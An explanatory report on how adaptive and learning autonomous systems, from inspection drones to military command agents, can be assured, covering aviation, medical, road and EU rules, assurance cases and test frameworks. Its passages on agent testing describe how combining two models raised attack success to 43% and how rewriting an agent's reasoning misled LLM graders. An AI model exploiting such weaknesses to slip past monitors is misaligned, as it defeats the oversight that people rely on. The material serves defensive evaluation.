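| The detector locates every person within 40 metres, to within 1 metre | Field trials, with misses counted separately in open fields and near pylons | A repair worker hangs behind a crossarm |
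| If the drone reacts 22.7 metres from a person who is standing still, it stops at least 10 metres away | Proofs of the monitor and braking program; measured braking rates in strong tailwinds | A heavier camera weakens the drone's braking |
| If the person keeps approaching, the drone can retreat or climb | Simulated encounters, compared with real flights towards a moving dummy | There is a power line above the drone and a second person behind it |
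| The first three claims remain true after every update to the planner | The update gate's tests and records | A new planner flies closer to the pylons, where the detector is less accurate |

The first claim allows the detector's position to be wrong by 1 metre, but the second, the braking proof, assumes that the distance is exact. If the detector reports 22.7 metres when the person is really 21.7 metres away, the drone travels 12.7 metres and stops 9 metres from the person, which breaches the clearance rule even though both claims are true. The company can correct this mistake by making the drone react at a reported distance of 23.7 metres.

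The last defeater is specific to adaptive agents, because an update to the planner can make the old detector trials unrepresentative. The company therefore has to record the versions and conditions that produced each piece of evidence. It also has to show that the remaining risks add up to less than 0.1% over 1,000 flights, and tests alone can't show this for failures this rare.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that built a safety case for drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS and the radio signal can fail. The project focused on one ability, retracing the route and landing safely after a failure. The hazards it listed ranged from flying too close to a wall to causing an explosion, and its evidence came from laboratory experiments and a mine simulator. Farrell and colleagues still consider the assurance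 of autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

### Why learned software fits badly into DO-178C

Regulators usually approve small drones by assessing the risk of the planned operation. They require much more evidence for the software in airliners, and most manufacturers provide it by following DO-178C, a standard from the US organisation RTCA. The standard has five software levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have. Failures of level A software could be catastrophic, those of level C software could have major but less severe effects, and those of level E software do not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

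Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements, develop the code from them and record which code implements each requirement. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction to find a requirement that nobody implemented or code that serves no purpose. Tests must execute every statement at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

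The drone's person detector could pass the level C coverage test and still be unsafe. The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers, so processing a single photograph can execute nearly every statement. The detector's weights determine what it recognises, and engineers can't link particular weights to a requirement such as "find people on pylons". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee that is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies this lack of traceability as a central gap in current certification.

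The problem affects more than one standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* points out that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* adds that existing practice has no requirements for learning from data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill the gap with "learning assurance". EASA expects developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the trained component performs as required, and that it works on data it has not seen. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the data. For the drone, the company would have to show that its training and test pictures include enough people on pylons, in their actual working positions and light.

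### Learned and learning AI

The FAA wants different assurance methods for learned AI, which stays fixed after training, and learning AI, which adapts in the environment where it operates. A developer can assure a learned system during design and validation, according to passages from the FAA's AI safety roadmap quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. Learning systems may later change in ways that weaken "their original safety profile", the FAA warns in a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

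For the inspection drone, the boundary between learned and learning AI can depend on who releases an update. If an automatic gate installs each new planner between flights, the drone adapts in service and is learning AI. If engineers review and release each version themselves, the company could reasonably treat the planner as learned AI with frequent updates, because the designer still controls which version flies. The planner's code might be identical in both cases.

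The FAA holds the designer responsible for the system's performance, which is why control matters. In its roadmap, the FAA rejects descriptions of AI as a copilot or crew member because they blur who is accountable. If an adaptive agent produced its own next version, the company that designed the agent would still be responsible, even for a planner that none of its engineers had seen.

The FAA suggests that developers first gain experience with a method on experimental aircraft and small uncrewed aircraft, which don't have to meet the standard for scheduled passenger flights. Inspection drones are therefore an easier place to start, but a good record on rural power lines would be little evidence that the method is safe in an airliner.

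### Where the aviation rules stand

As of December 2026, neither the new European rules nor the joint technical standard was final. EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them, in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

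EASA's guidance has moved further than its rules. The second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, dealt mainly with supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. EASA said that at first it would not accept components trained this way at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, and would accept those trained by unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on August 12.

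The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that takes place before deployment, and only up to level C. It deliberately excludes learning in service to limit risk, so a deployed model is assessed for qualification as ordinary software.

The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft and now gives a target date of December 31, 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

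Publication would therefore help the company only if it froze the planner, and perhaps not even then, because assessors might put the detector above level C if a person it missed could die. Researchers are working on the higher levels. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) sets out an argument for a level A system that lines up an aircraft with the runway. It uses Overarching Properties, a method that replaces the long list of objectives with three broad claims. The developers must show that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The runway system is a test case for the method, so the paper is not a precedent for certifying such a system.

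### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

American medical regulation already permits something close to an update gate. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

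The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan for updating a device's model into three parts. The first describes each intended change, including whether the update is automatic and whether every device receives the same update. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against fixed pass marks and releasing it. The third assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, separately and together. The device must keep its intended use, and the manufacturer can't release a version that fails the tests.

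An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe. The FDA's rules for this type of device require the manufacturer to define in advance how large a change can be before it might significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the manufacturer must specify the measurements, pass marks and methods of analysis. Retraining the software to recognise good heart images more reliably could fit within such a protocol, but guiding the probe over a different organ would be a new use and need a new application.

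A similar plan for the drone might let the planner change the order of pylon visits, provided that the drone flies no faster than 8 metres per second and passes a fixed set of simulated and real flights. The plan would not cover the earlier update that raised the speed to 9 metres per second. It also would not cover flying at night, even if the drone did it well in tests.

The law also prevents a long series of small, permitted changes from becoming the baseline for a new device. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they may compare the new device only with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

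In effect, the FDA reviews the update gate once and then relies on it. This is more practical than reviewing every version, but the gate has the weaknesses of any statistical test. If a manufacturer checks each retrained model against the same patients' images, later versions may fit those images better without performing better on other patients. Meeting the pass marks also gives little evidence of how a model will perform at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test. The plan can include only changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, which suits a retrained image classifier better than an agent that writes its own tools.

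### Three road standards

Car manufacturers use separate standards for parts that break and for parts that work as designed but aren't good enough.

| Standard | Main subject | Example in a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | The cable to the front camera breaks |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards caused by the limits of a system that has no fault, or by foreseeable misuse | The camera works, but low sun hides a pedestrian |
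| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle and its support | In a blackout, cars send more requests for confirmation than remote staff can answer |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injury, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings determine which of four safety levels applies, from A to D (the strictest). In an ordinary car, the third rating depends largely on the driver, who might brake when an assistance system fails, but a driverless car has no driver to do this.

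Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that make a fault-free system behave dangerously, such as low sun or an unusual load on a truck. They then improve the system or restrict where it operates, and keep searching for unknown dangerous situations until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The drone's failure to detect a worker behind a crossarm is this kind of problem, because nothing has broken and replacing the camera with an identical one would not help.

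UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case that addresses long lists of hazards and common mistakes, though a developer can leave out an item with a justification. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but only for hazards caused by faults. UL 4600 is broader, covering maintenance, remote support, machine learning and how people behave around the vehicle. It prescribes no particular design, number of test miles or acceptable accident rate, so two vehicles can conform to it and differ greatly in safety.

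The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case is true in operation. If a developer claims that its cars stop for school buses, the indicator could be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 buses encountered. That measure would have revealed the fault in Waymo's cars even while their crash rate stayed low.

Because UL 4600 does not prescribe a technology, a developer could in principle use it for a car that learns in service. The developer would have to argue that every claim still holds as the car learns, and the standard provides no method for proving this. UL 4600 relies more on the quality of the argument and the independence of its assessors than the aviation draft does, which excludes such systems.

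### The EU AI Act on systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. One of them, Article 15, requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. A drone that photographs pylons could develop such a loop if its planner avoided difficult pylons, collected few pictures of them and then treated them as unimportant.

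Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. This closely resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves under the Act, so the same company may write the list of permitted changes and decide that it is adequate.

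An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main obligations. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products.

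Articles 15 and 43 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to the drone. For aircraft, the Act works through aviation law, and its Article 108 requires future aviation rules to take account of Chapter III, Section 2. EASA describes its first proposal as a response to that section. Section 2 includes Article 15, on feedback loops, but not Article 43, on predetermined changes. Aviation regulators therefore have to consider feedback loops, but Article 108 does not require them to offer a route for predetermined changes.

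### Assurance cases that change with the system

A safety case goes out of date when the system changes, and keeping it current takes a lot of work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that developers mostly update their cases by hand, which is slow and prone to error, and that they tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects. Researchers have therefore tried to connect the case to the system, so that software can identify the affected claims and replace the evidence.

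ENTRUST, the method developed by Calinescu and colleagues, does this for software that reconfigures itself. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that measures properties of the sea. It can change its speed and switch sensors on and off. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors.

Before deployment, the developers verify the controller and write a partial assurance case, with gaps for evidence that does not exist yet. When a sensor slows down or fails, the controller uses a mathematical model to check the available configurations against the requirements. It picks one that passes and adds the result to the case. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle must stop.

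ENTRUST re-verifies the system at every change, which is feasible because the changes are simple. The underwater vehicle chooses among speeds and sensor settings that the developers have already modelled, whereas a language-model agent might write a new program. ENTRUST also assumes that the vehicle and its requirements are correct. The demonstrations, on the vehicle and a currency-trading service, were proofs of concept.

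The more ambitious Continuous Assurance Framework, proposed by Abeywickrama and colleagues, covers design, operation and later changes. During operation, monitors would check the assumptions behind each claim and score how much confidence the evidence deserves. If the score fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the software would reopen the claim. After an update, the software would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would renew the evidence in order of cost and importance to safety.

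So far, the researchers have demonstrated only the design stage, on a model of a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. A safety program slows the robot when radiation passes one limit and stops it at a higher one. A model checker examined all 209 of the program's states and confirmed that it can't deadlock. A second tool calculated probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden area. When someone edits the properties for the second tool, a plug-in repeats the analysis and rewrites the matching part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to link the first tool's results by hand and add the labels that future monitors would need.

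The framework shows that software can keep the argument in an assurance case consistent with the latest results from a model, which removes copying errors. It leaves the operating and update stages, and components that learn, to future work, so it has not shown that an assurance case can stay current as an adaptive agent changes.

The robot example also contains an error that automation would preserve. One property is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower mode. The formula requires only that, with probability 1, at some moment radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in that mode. A robot that failed to slow down at one warning but did so at the next could satisfy it. The plug-in would put the formula and its result into the assurance case without detecting that they do not match the claim.

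The emergency mode needs a similar check. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it in their discussion as an immediate withdrawal, but in their model the robot stops where radiation has just passed the critical limit and waits to be retrieved. If people have to fetch it, the fallback may keep the robot within its mission rules but expose those people to radiation.

### When a safety case confirms itself

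In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to document this.

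Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage mistakes because engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them search for ways the system could cause an accident. A long, well-organised argument can also impress a reviewer who has no time to check whether the tests support its claims.

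Supporters of safety cases can cite the same review, in which Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended shorter cases that the people who operate the system can understand. Fixed lists of objectives can also fail. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. The software did what its specification required, and checking code against requirements offers little protection when the requirements are wrong.

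Defeaters partly answer Leveson's objection, because developers have to write down what could prove them wrong. Some researchers measure confidence by the share of defeaters the developers have eliminated. But this share can be high because the developers listed only easy ones. If nobody at the power company thinks of a worker behind a crossarm, the drone's case could reach 100% and still have its most dangerous gap. People who did not build the drone, and whose reputation depends on finding faults, are more likely to think of that worker.

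Operating data are harder to dismiss. If the company decides in advance to reopen its claim about the detector after a single missed person, its engineers can't later set the event aside as unusual. The rule works only if someone records missed people without relying on the drone's own data, and if reopening the claim leads to action, such as grounding the drones or returning to an earlier planner.

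AI could make self-confirming paperwork much easier to produce. Ryan reports that a system for helping engineers with certification documents was among ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September conference. In a paper for aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) proposed that such tools may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool would have to qualify to a standard that matches the risk. Under that proposal, the power company could let an AI draft the drone's safety case, but a second AI that shared the first one's training and assumptions would be a poor verifier.

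## Testing and licensing of military autonomy

If the power company loses confidence in its safety case, it can ground the drone until its engineers have better evidence, but a military commander in the middle of an operation may not be able to wait. An enemy will also look for conditions that nobody tested.

In 2016, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the US military, proposed licensing adaptive autonomous systems much as a state licenses drivers (Tate, Grier and colleagues, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*). A driver's licence allows someone to drive certain vehicles on public roads, and a bus or a motorcycle needs a separate one. A machine's licence would list the missions, the environments and the way of operating for which there is enough evidence.

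### A licence that widens with evidence

IDA's example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Strong wind pushes the drone off its path and makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. Its first licence would cover light wind over flat ground. Later licences would add either stronger wind or obstacles, and only the last would allow both, because a drone that copes with each difficulty separately may fail when they occur together. The licensing process has five main steps:

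1. Developers and users write down what the system must and must not do, as claims that someone can test.
2. For each claim, they build a "normative oracle", a procedure that scores the system's behaviour against an independent standard. The oracle need not know the best action in advance. Choosing a path through rough terrain is hard, but anyone can tell that a vehicle has got stuck.
3. Testers run the system's real code in a simulated environment, first in separate modules and then as a whole, with human operators taking part. They also test the physical system.
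4. An authority licenses the missions and conditions that the evidence supports. If these are useful enough, the armed forces start using the system within those limits.
5. Records from the field join the test results and can support a wider licence.

A system that learns needs new tests after it changes. It could be retested at fixed intervals, or when a monitor detects that its decisions increasingly depart from the standard. If the new results support only a narrower licence, the operators may be able to reset the system to the version they first fielded.

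The licence could also limit how much the system may learn. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues describe an aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing. It might learn to approach more slowly, brake more gently and use more runway, which would be a problem on a short runway. An enemy could also deliberately train the system to respond in a certain way, by rewarding that response when little is at stake, and exploit it later. Unlike the power company's update gate, which has to cope with unrepresentative data, a military one has to assume that an opponent may be choosing the data.

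An examiner can learn a lot from a short road test because people who can drive in one town can usually drive in the next. Testers can't assume this of a machine, so each licence that covers a wider range of conditions needs its own evidence. If ten conditions such as wind, darkness and jamming can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, and testers would have to show that some of them don't need separate trials.

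### What IDA's proposal required

Tate and colleagues listed six requirements for licensing:

- explicit requirements for safety and effectiveness
- formal methods during development
- models of the intended behaviour, from which the oracles come
- a virtual testbed
- runtime monitoring
- periodic recertification of systems that learn

Runtime monitors themselves need independent checks. The Boeing 787's transponder broadcasts the aircraft's position. Engineers built a test for misaligned transponder data packets into the software that handled such errors. They set no performance standard for the new error handler and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

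Tate and colleagues thought licensing could work, but concluded that the test methods of 2016 were not good enough for fielding autonomous systems that learn. Developers lacked reliable ways to turn requirements written in ordinary language into testable ones. They also could not say how much confidence a mixture of proofs, test results and other evidence justified.

Later defence work has drawn more on the proposal's use of claims and evidence than on its licence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, would similarly require developers to show that a system achieves its purpose within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in use. This would require continued monitoring and retesting.

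Kapusta and colleagues also warn that separate reviews can each miss the same danger. A security team might check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, without either asking whether a deceptive pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to develop ways to assure learning systems both before and during operation. One test case was an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline.

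In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) varied conditions such as the weather and time of day in a flight simulator. Their software automatically found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They traced the causes and retrained the taxiing system's neural network, which eliminated several of the failures.

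This was an improvement in finding and repairing faults, but engineers did the retraining and could test the result before anyone used it. The experiment therefore provides no guarantee for an aircraft that retrains itself in service.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Military developers now also want software agents for command and control, the work of directing forces. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They asked what each practice takes for granted about the test article, and found eight assumptions that agents weaken:

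| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test examples from each | It combines actions in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiable inputs | They know what information the system will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Fixed connections | The tools, databases and platforms it uses stay as tested | New ones join after certification |
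| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was when they designed the test | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
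| Composability | A component behaves in the full system as it did alone | Agents act on one another's unpredictable messages |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and can intervene in time | It can act too quickly, or change too much, for a person to follow |

One of the study's scenarios shows why sorting behaviour into classes is difficult. An agent proposes two changes to the positions of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the main force's screening unit an hour before that force goes into action. Both reassign a single unit, so testers might put them in the same class and test only the harmless one.

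### Two assumptions aboard a naval task group

In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared map of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It combines data from radar, airborne surveillance, underwater microphones and allied reports, and requests more where it finds gaps. Each new watch of officers takes over the map from the previous one.

Suppose testers measure how much radar jamming degrades the agent's map of ship positions by running the agent with and without jamming. During jamming, the agent relies more on allied reports, which happen to be fresh and accurate in the test. The map is equally good in both conditions, so the testers conclude that jamming does little harm. At sea, the allied reports are an hour old, and the same jamming leaves ships in the wrong places on the map. The test missed this harm because the agent changed its sources when its radar was jammed.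 The testers could separate the two effects by recording every source the agent uses and repeating the trials with older reports.

The assumption that the evidence is still current can fail even if nobody changes the software. Suppose that during the night the agent detects a slow vessel, infers that it is a fishing boat, and saves this guess without marking it as one. The morning officer reads "fishing boat" as if someone had seen one, and the agent stops requesting data about the vessel. The certification tests did not cover the agent's behaviour after such a guess because it started each test with an empty memory.

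The officers are using an agent whose memory holds weeks of accumulated guesses, but it was tested with an empty memory. The test results are genuine, the paperwork is complete, and the model, code and version number still match the certificate. A rule that requires new tests after a declared change has not been broken, because nobody has declared one.

An assurance case needs an argument that links its evidence to its claims, and according to Richard and colleagues, that link is what fails. Repeating the original tests would not repair the link, and although freezing the agent's memory would repair it, the officers would lose the continuity that made them want the agent.

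Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing a military system. Classified programmes may already have solved some of them. Still, experiments on civilian agents give direct evidence for two of the eight problems, showing that repeated runs under the same conditions often differ and that a growing memory can make an agent less safe.

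### Ten narrower claims

Public evidence does not support a broad claim that a military agent will behave in service as it did in tests, according to Richard and colleagues. They derive ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods improve:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only for a stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from a declared operating domain | An enemy can create conditions nobody declared |
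| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Checks on each step and tool call | Open-ended reasoning has no complete answer key |
| High-consequence actions pass a rule check before they take effect | Runtime monitors and proofs about their rules | Mission goals are often too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can distinguish a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Many runs from the same starting memory | A stable average can hide unstable results on particular tasks |
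| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and experiments that alter the memory | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach every affected memory and plan in time | Records of which conclusions depend on which data | The agent may act on the error first |
| Differences between a group of agents and its separately tested members have known causes | Tests of the group in different arrangements | The number of arrangements grows quickly |
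| Testers can observe and describe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Free-form language has no fixed specification |
| They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | Planted errors | A correctly formatted message can still be false |
| They can detect new abilities or goals that emerge in a group | Monitoring of how the agents coordinate | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

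The claim about checking rules is the closest to current practice, since runtime monitors for software agents already exist. The claims about groups of agents have much weaker support. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained harmful output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment was not military, but it shows that testing agents separately can miss most of the danger. They also cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

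Language models that grade an agent's steps can also be misled. In another cited study, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence that text might therefore get a bad plan approved.

One proposal is for the navy to keep an untouched copy of the certified agent and regularly give it the same live data as the agent in service. If the copy reported an unknown vessel where the agent in service reported a fishing boat, the officers would have a reason to look again. They would first need to know how often two identical copies disagree, and the comparison would not show which agent was right.

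When evidence is unavailable, Richard and colleagues want each approval to have an expiry condition and a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. As with IDA's licence, permission to use the system lapses unless someone renews the evidence.

### Supervision remains untested

None of the ten claims establishes that a human supervisor can control the agent. Richard and colleagues identify supervision as a problem but do not assess solutions. Assessing them would require experiments with people, and testers would have to measure the agent's reliability before they could judge whether an officer trusts it too much.

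If an officer approves 99 of 100 recommendations, the agent may be nearly always right, or the officer may have stopped checking, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. Testers could also insert recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the officer rejects.

### US policy and Agent Network

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions,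 such as certain defensive systems.

The directive requires new tests if machine learning changes how a weapon operates. This is the right rule for an adaptive system, but it works only if someone notices the change. The directive also sets no general failure rate or amount of testing, so each programme must decide both.

In 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

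*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports a committee vote, which does not by itself make law. The scope of any such rules depends on how they define "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what the term means.

In June 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues quote the department's promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

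That promise commits the department to activities but doesn't specify a property, operating domain or acceptable failure rate, so test results could neither confirm nor refute it. Because a person chooses among the options, Agent Network may not count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if commanders come to approve nearly everything it suggests.

### Buying the prohibitions separately

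In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) advise officials who buy autonomous military systems. The thesis is not official policy. It focuses on undersea drones, which may spend long periods out of contact with their operators. Buyers usually specify what a system must do, but Fasano and Silva want them to give equal weight to "negative requirements", which state what it must never do.

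A runtime monitor called a sidecar would enforce these prohibitions. The navy could buy it under a separate contract, so that the company rewarded for mission performance would not also control the safety limits. Developers could keep improving the mission software, but each new version would have to pass tests against the same prohibitions, including tests with deliberately introduced faults.

The separate contract is useful because it removes an incentive to weaken the limits. But Fasano and Silva only propose a design for managing programmes and give no measurements of how well it works.

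### The Minab school strike

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Maven, Palantir's AI-based targeting system, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the causes remain disputed.

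If outdated intelligence was to blame for the strike, the software could have worked exactly as specified. A sidecar with a proved ban on attacking schools would still have allowed the strike if its database listed the building as a military site. An officer who checked the target against the same database would have found no problem either.

A rule could block any target without a recent image, but someone would still need time to study the image and the authority to stop the strike. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many people can share that work, but a proof about the targeting software would not show whether any of them had enough time to notice a school in the image.

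## Two published frameworks compared with the requirements

Military buyers can order tests before they field an adaptive agent, but a company that builds on a published framework often has only the developer's documents from which to judge how much of a guarantee it has. Two frameworks from 2026 are useful examples because their developers describe them in detail and disclose gaps. The Adaptive Utility Agent is a small self-published project that offers its design to builders of robots and drones. SEA, from a team at the bank JPMorgan Chase, controls how a programming agent changes itself. Neither developer claims to have proved a whole agent safe.

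### A robot that acts only when it is confident

Tota (2026), in *Adaptive Utility Agents*, presents a software package that sends each question to one of several specialised language models, scores the answer and uses detected errors to correct later ones. For robots and drones, *Autonomous Systems* proposes this rule:

act if C ≥ C_min and E ≥ E_min; otherwise enter a safe state

C is the agent's confidence, and E is its efficacy, meaning its performance relative to a human baseline. The minimums depend on the setting. Tota suggests a minimum confidence of 0.70 for an industrial robot with nobody nearby, 0.85 for a delivery drone in hazardous conditions and 0.95 for a surgical robot, but calls these thresholds illustrative and tells developers to validate them for each application.

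Tota also claims that the rule is formally testable, because testers can check that the robot enters its safe state whenever confidence is too low. This is true, and a comparison between two numbers is simple enough to prove correct. But such a test doesn't check whether the confidence value is accurate. Suppose the power company sets its drone's minimum at 0.90, and testers feed the gate 1,000 lower values. The drone hovers every time. If the detector then misses the repair worker behind the crossarm and confidence stays at 0.97, the gate works as tested and the drone flies on.

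Tota, in *Theory*, calculates confidence as a running average:

C_new = 0.8·C_old + 0.2·s·(1 − penalty)

Here, s is the share of recent tests the agent passed, and the penalty applies when the agent contradicts itself. The result describes the agent's record in a whole subject area, so it cannot identify the one photograph in which the detector misses someone. For robots, Tota adds that confidence falls when a sensor degrades, but gives no formula for the decrease.

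Even an accurate score of this kind would not be the probability that an agent is safe. If there are no contradictions, C settles at the agent's pass rate, so a surgical agent that fails one test in 20 can reach the 0.95 minimum.

The rule also sets no minimum for safety, which appears only in a weighted score that the agent tries to maximise. For a drone in clear conditions, the weights are 0.50 for safety, 0.40 for efficiency and 0.10 for energy. A route that lowers the safety score by 0.2 and raises efficiency by 0.3 therefore gains 0.02 overall. Tota assigns hard limits, such as exclusion zones, to a separate "safety constraint specialist", and the framework chooses the most cautious option if the specialists disagree. But this specialist is another model that updates can change, so its limits need separate evidence. Tota also states that the framework does not replace hardware protections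 such as interlocks and physical barriers.

*Simulation results and routing experiment data* provides evidence about the confidence scores from a small experiment. The experiment consisted of 120 calls to small language models, divided equally among four ways of choosing a model. An auction-style method answered 26 of its 30 questions correctly, compared with 13 of 30 when a single small model answered everything. The auction method had a Brier score of 0.197. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

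Giving every answer a confidence of 26/30 would have scored 0.116. In the other three groups, too, a constant equal to the group's accuracy would have beaten the reported score. Nobody could have known those constants in advance, and 30 questions per group is a small sample. Still, a gate that relies on confidence needs confidence values that separate right answers from wrong ones better than a constant does.

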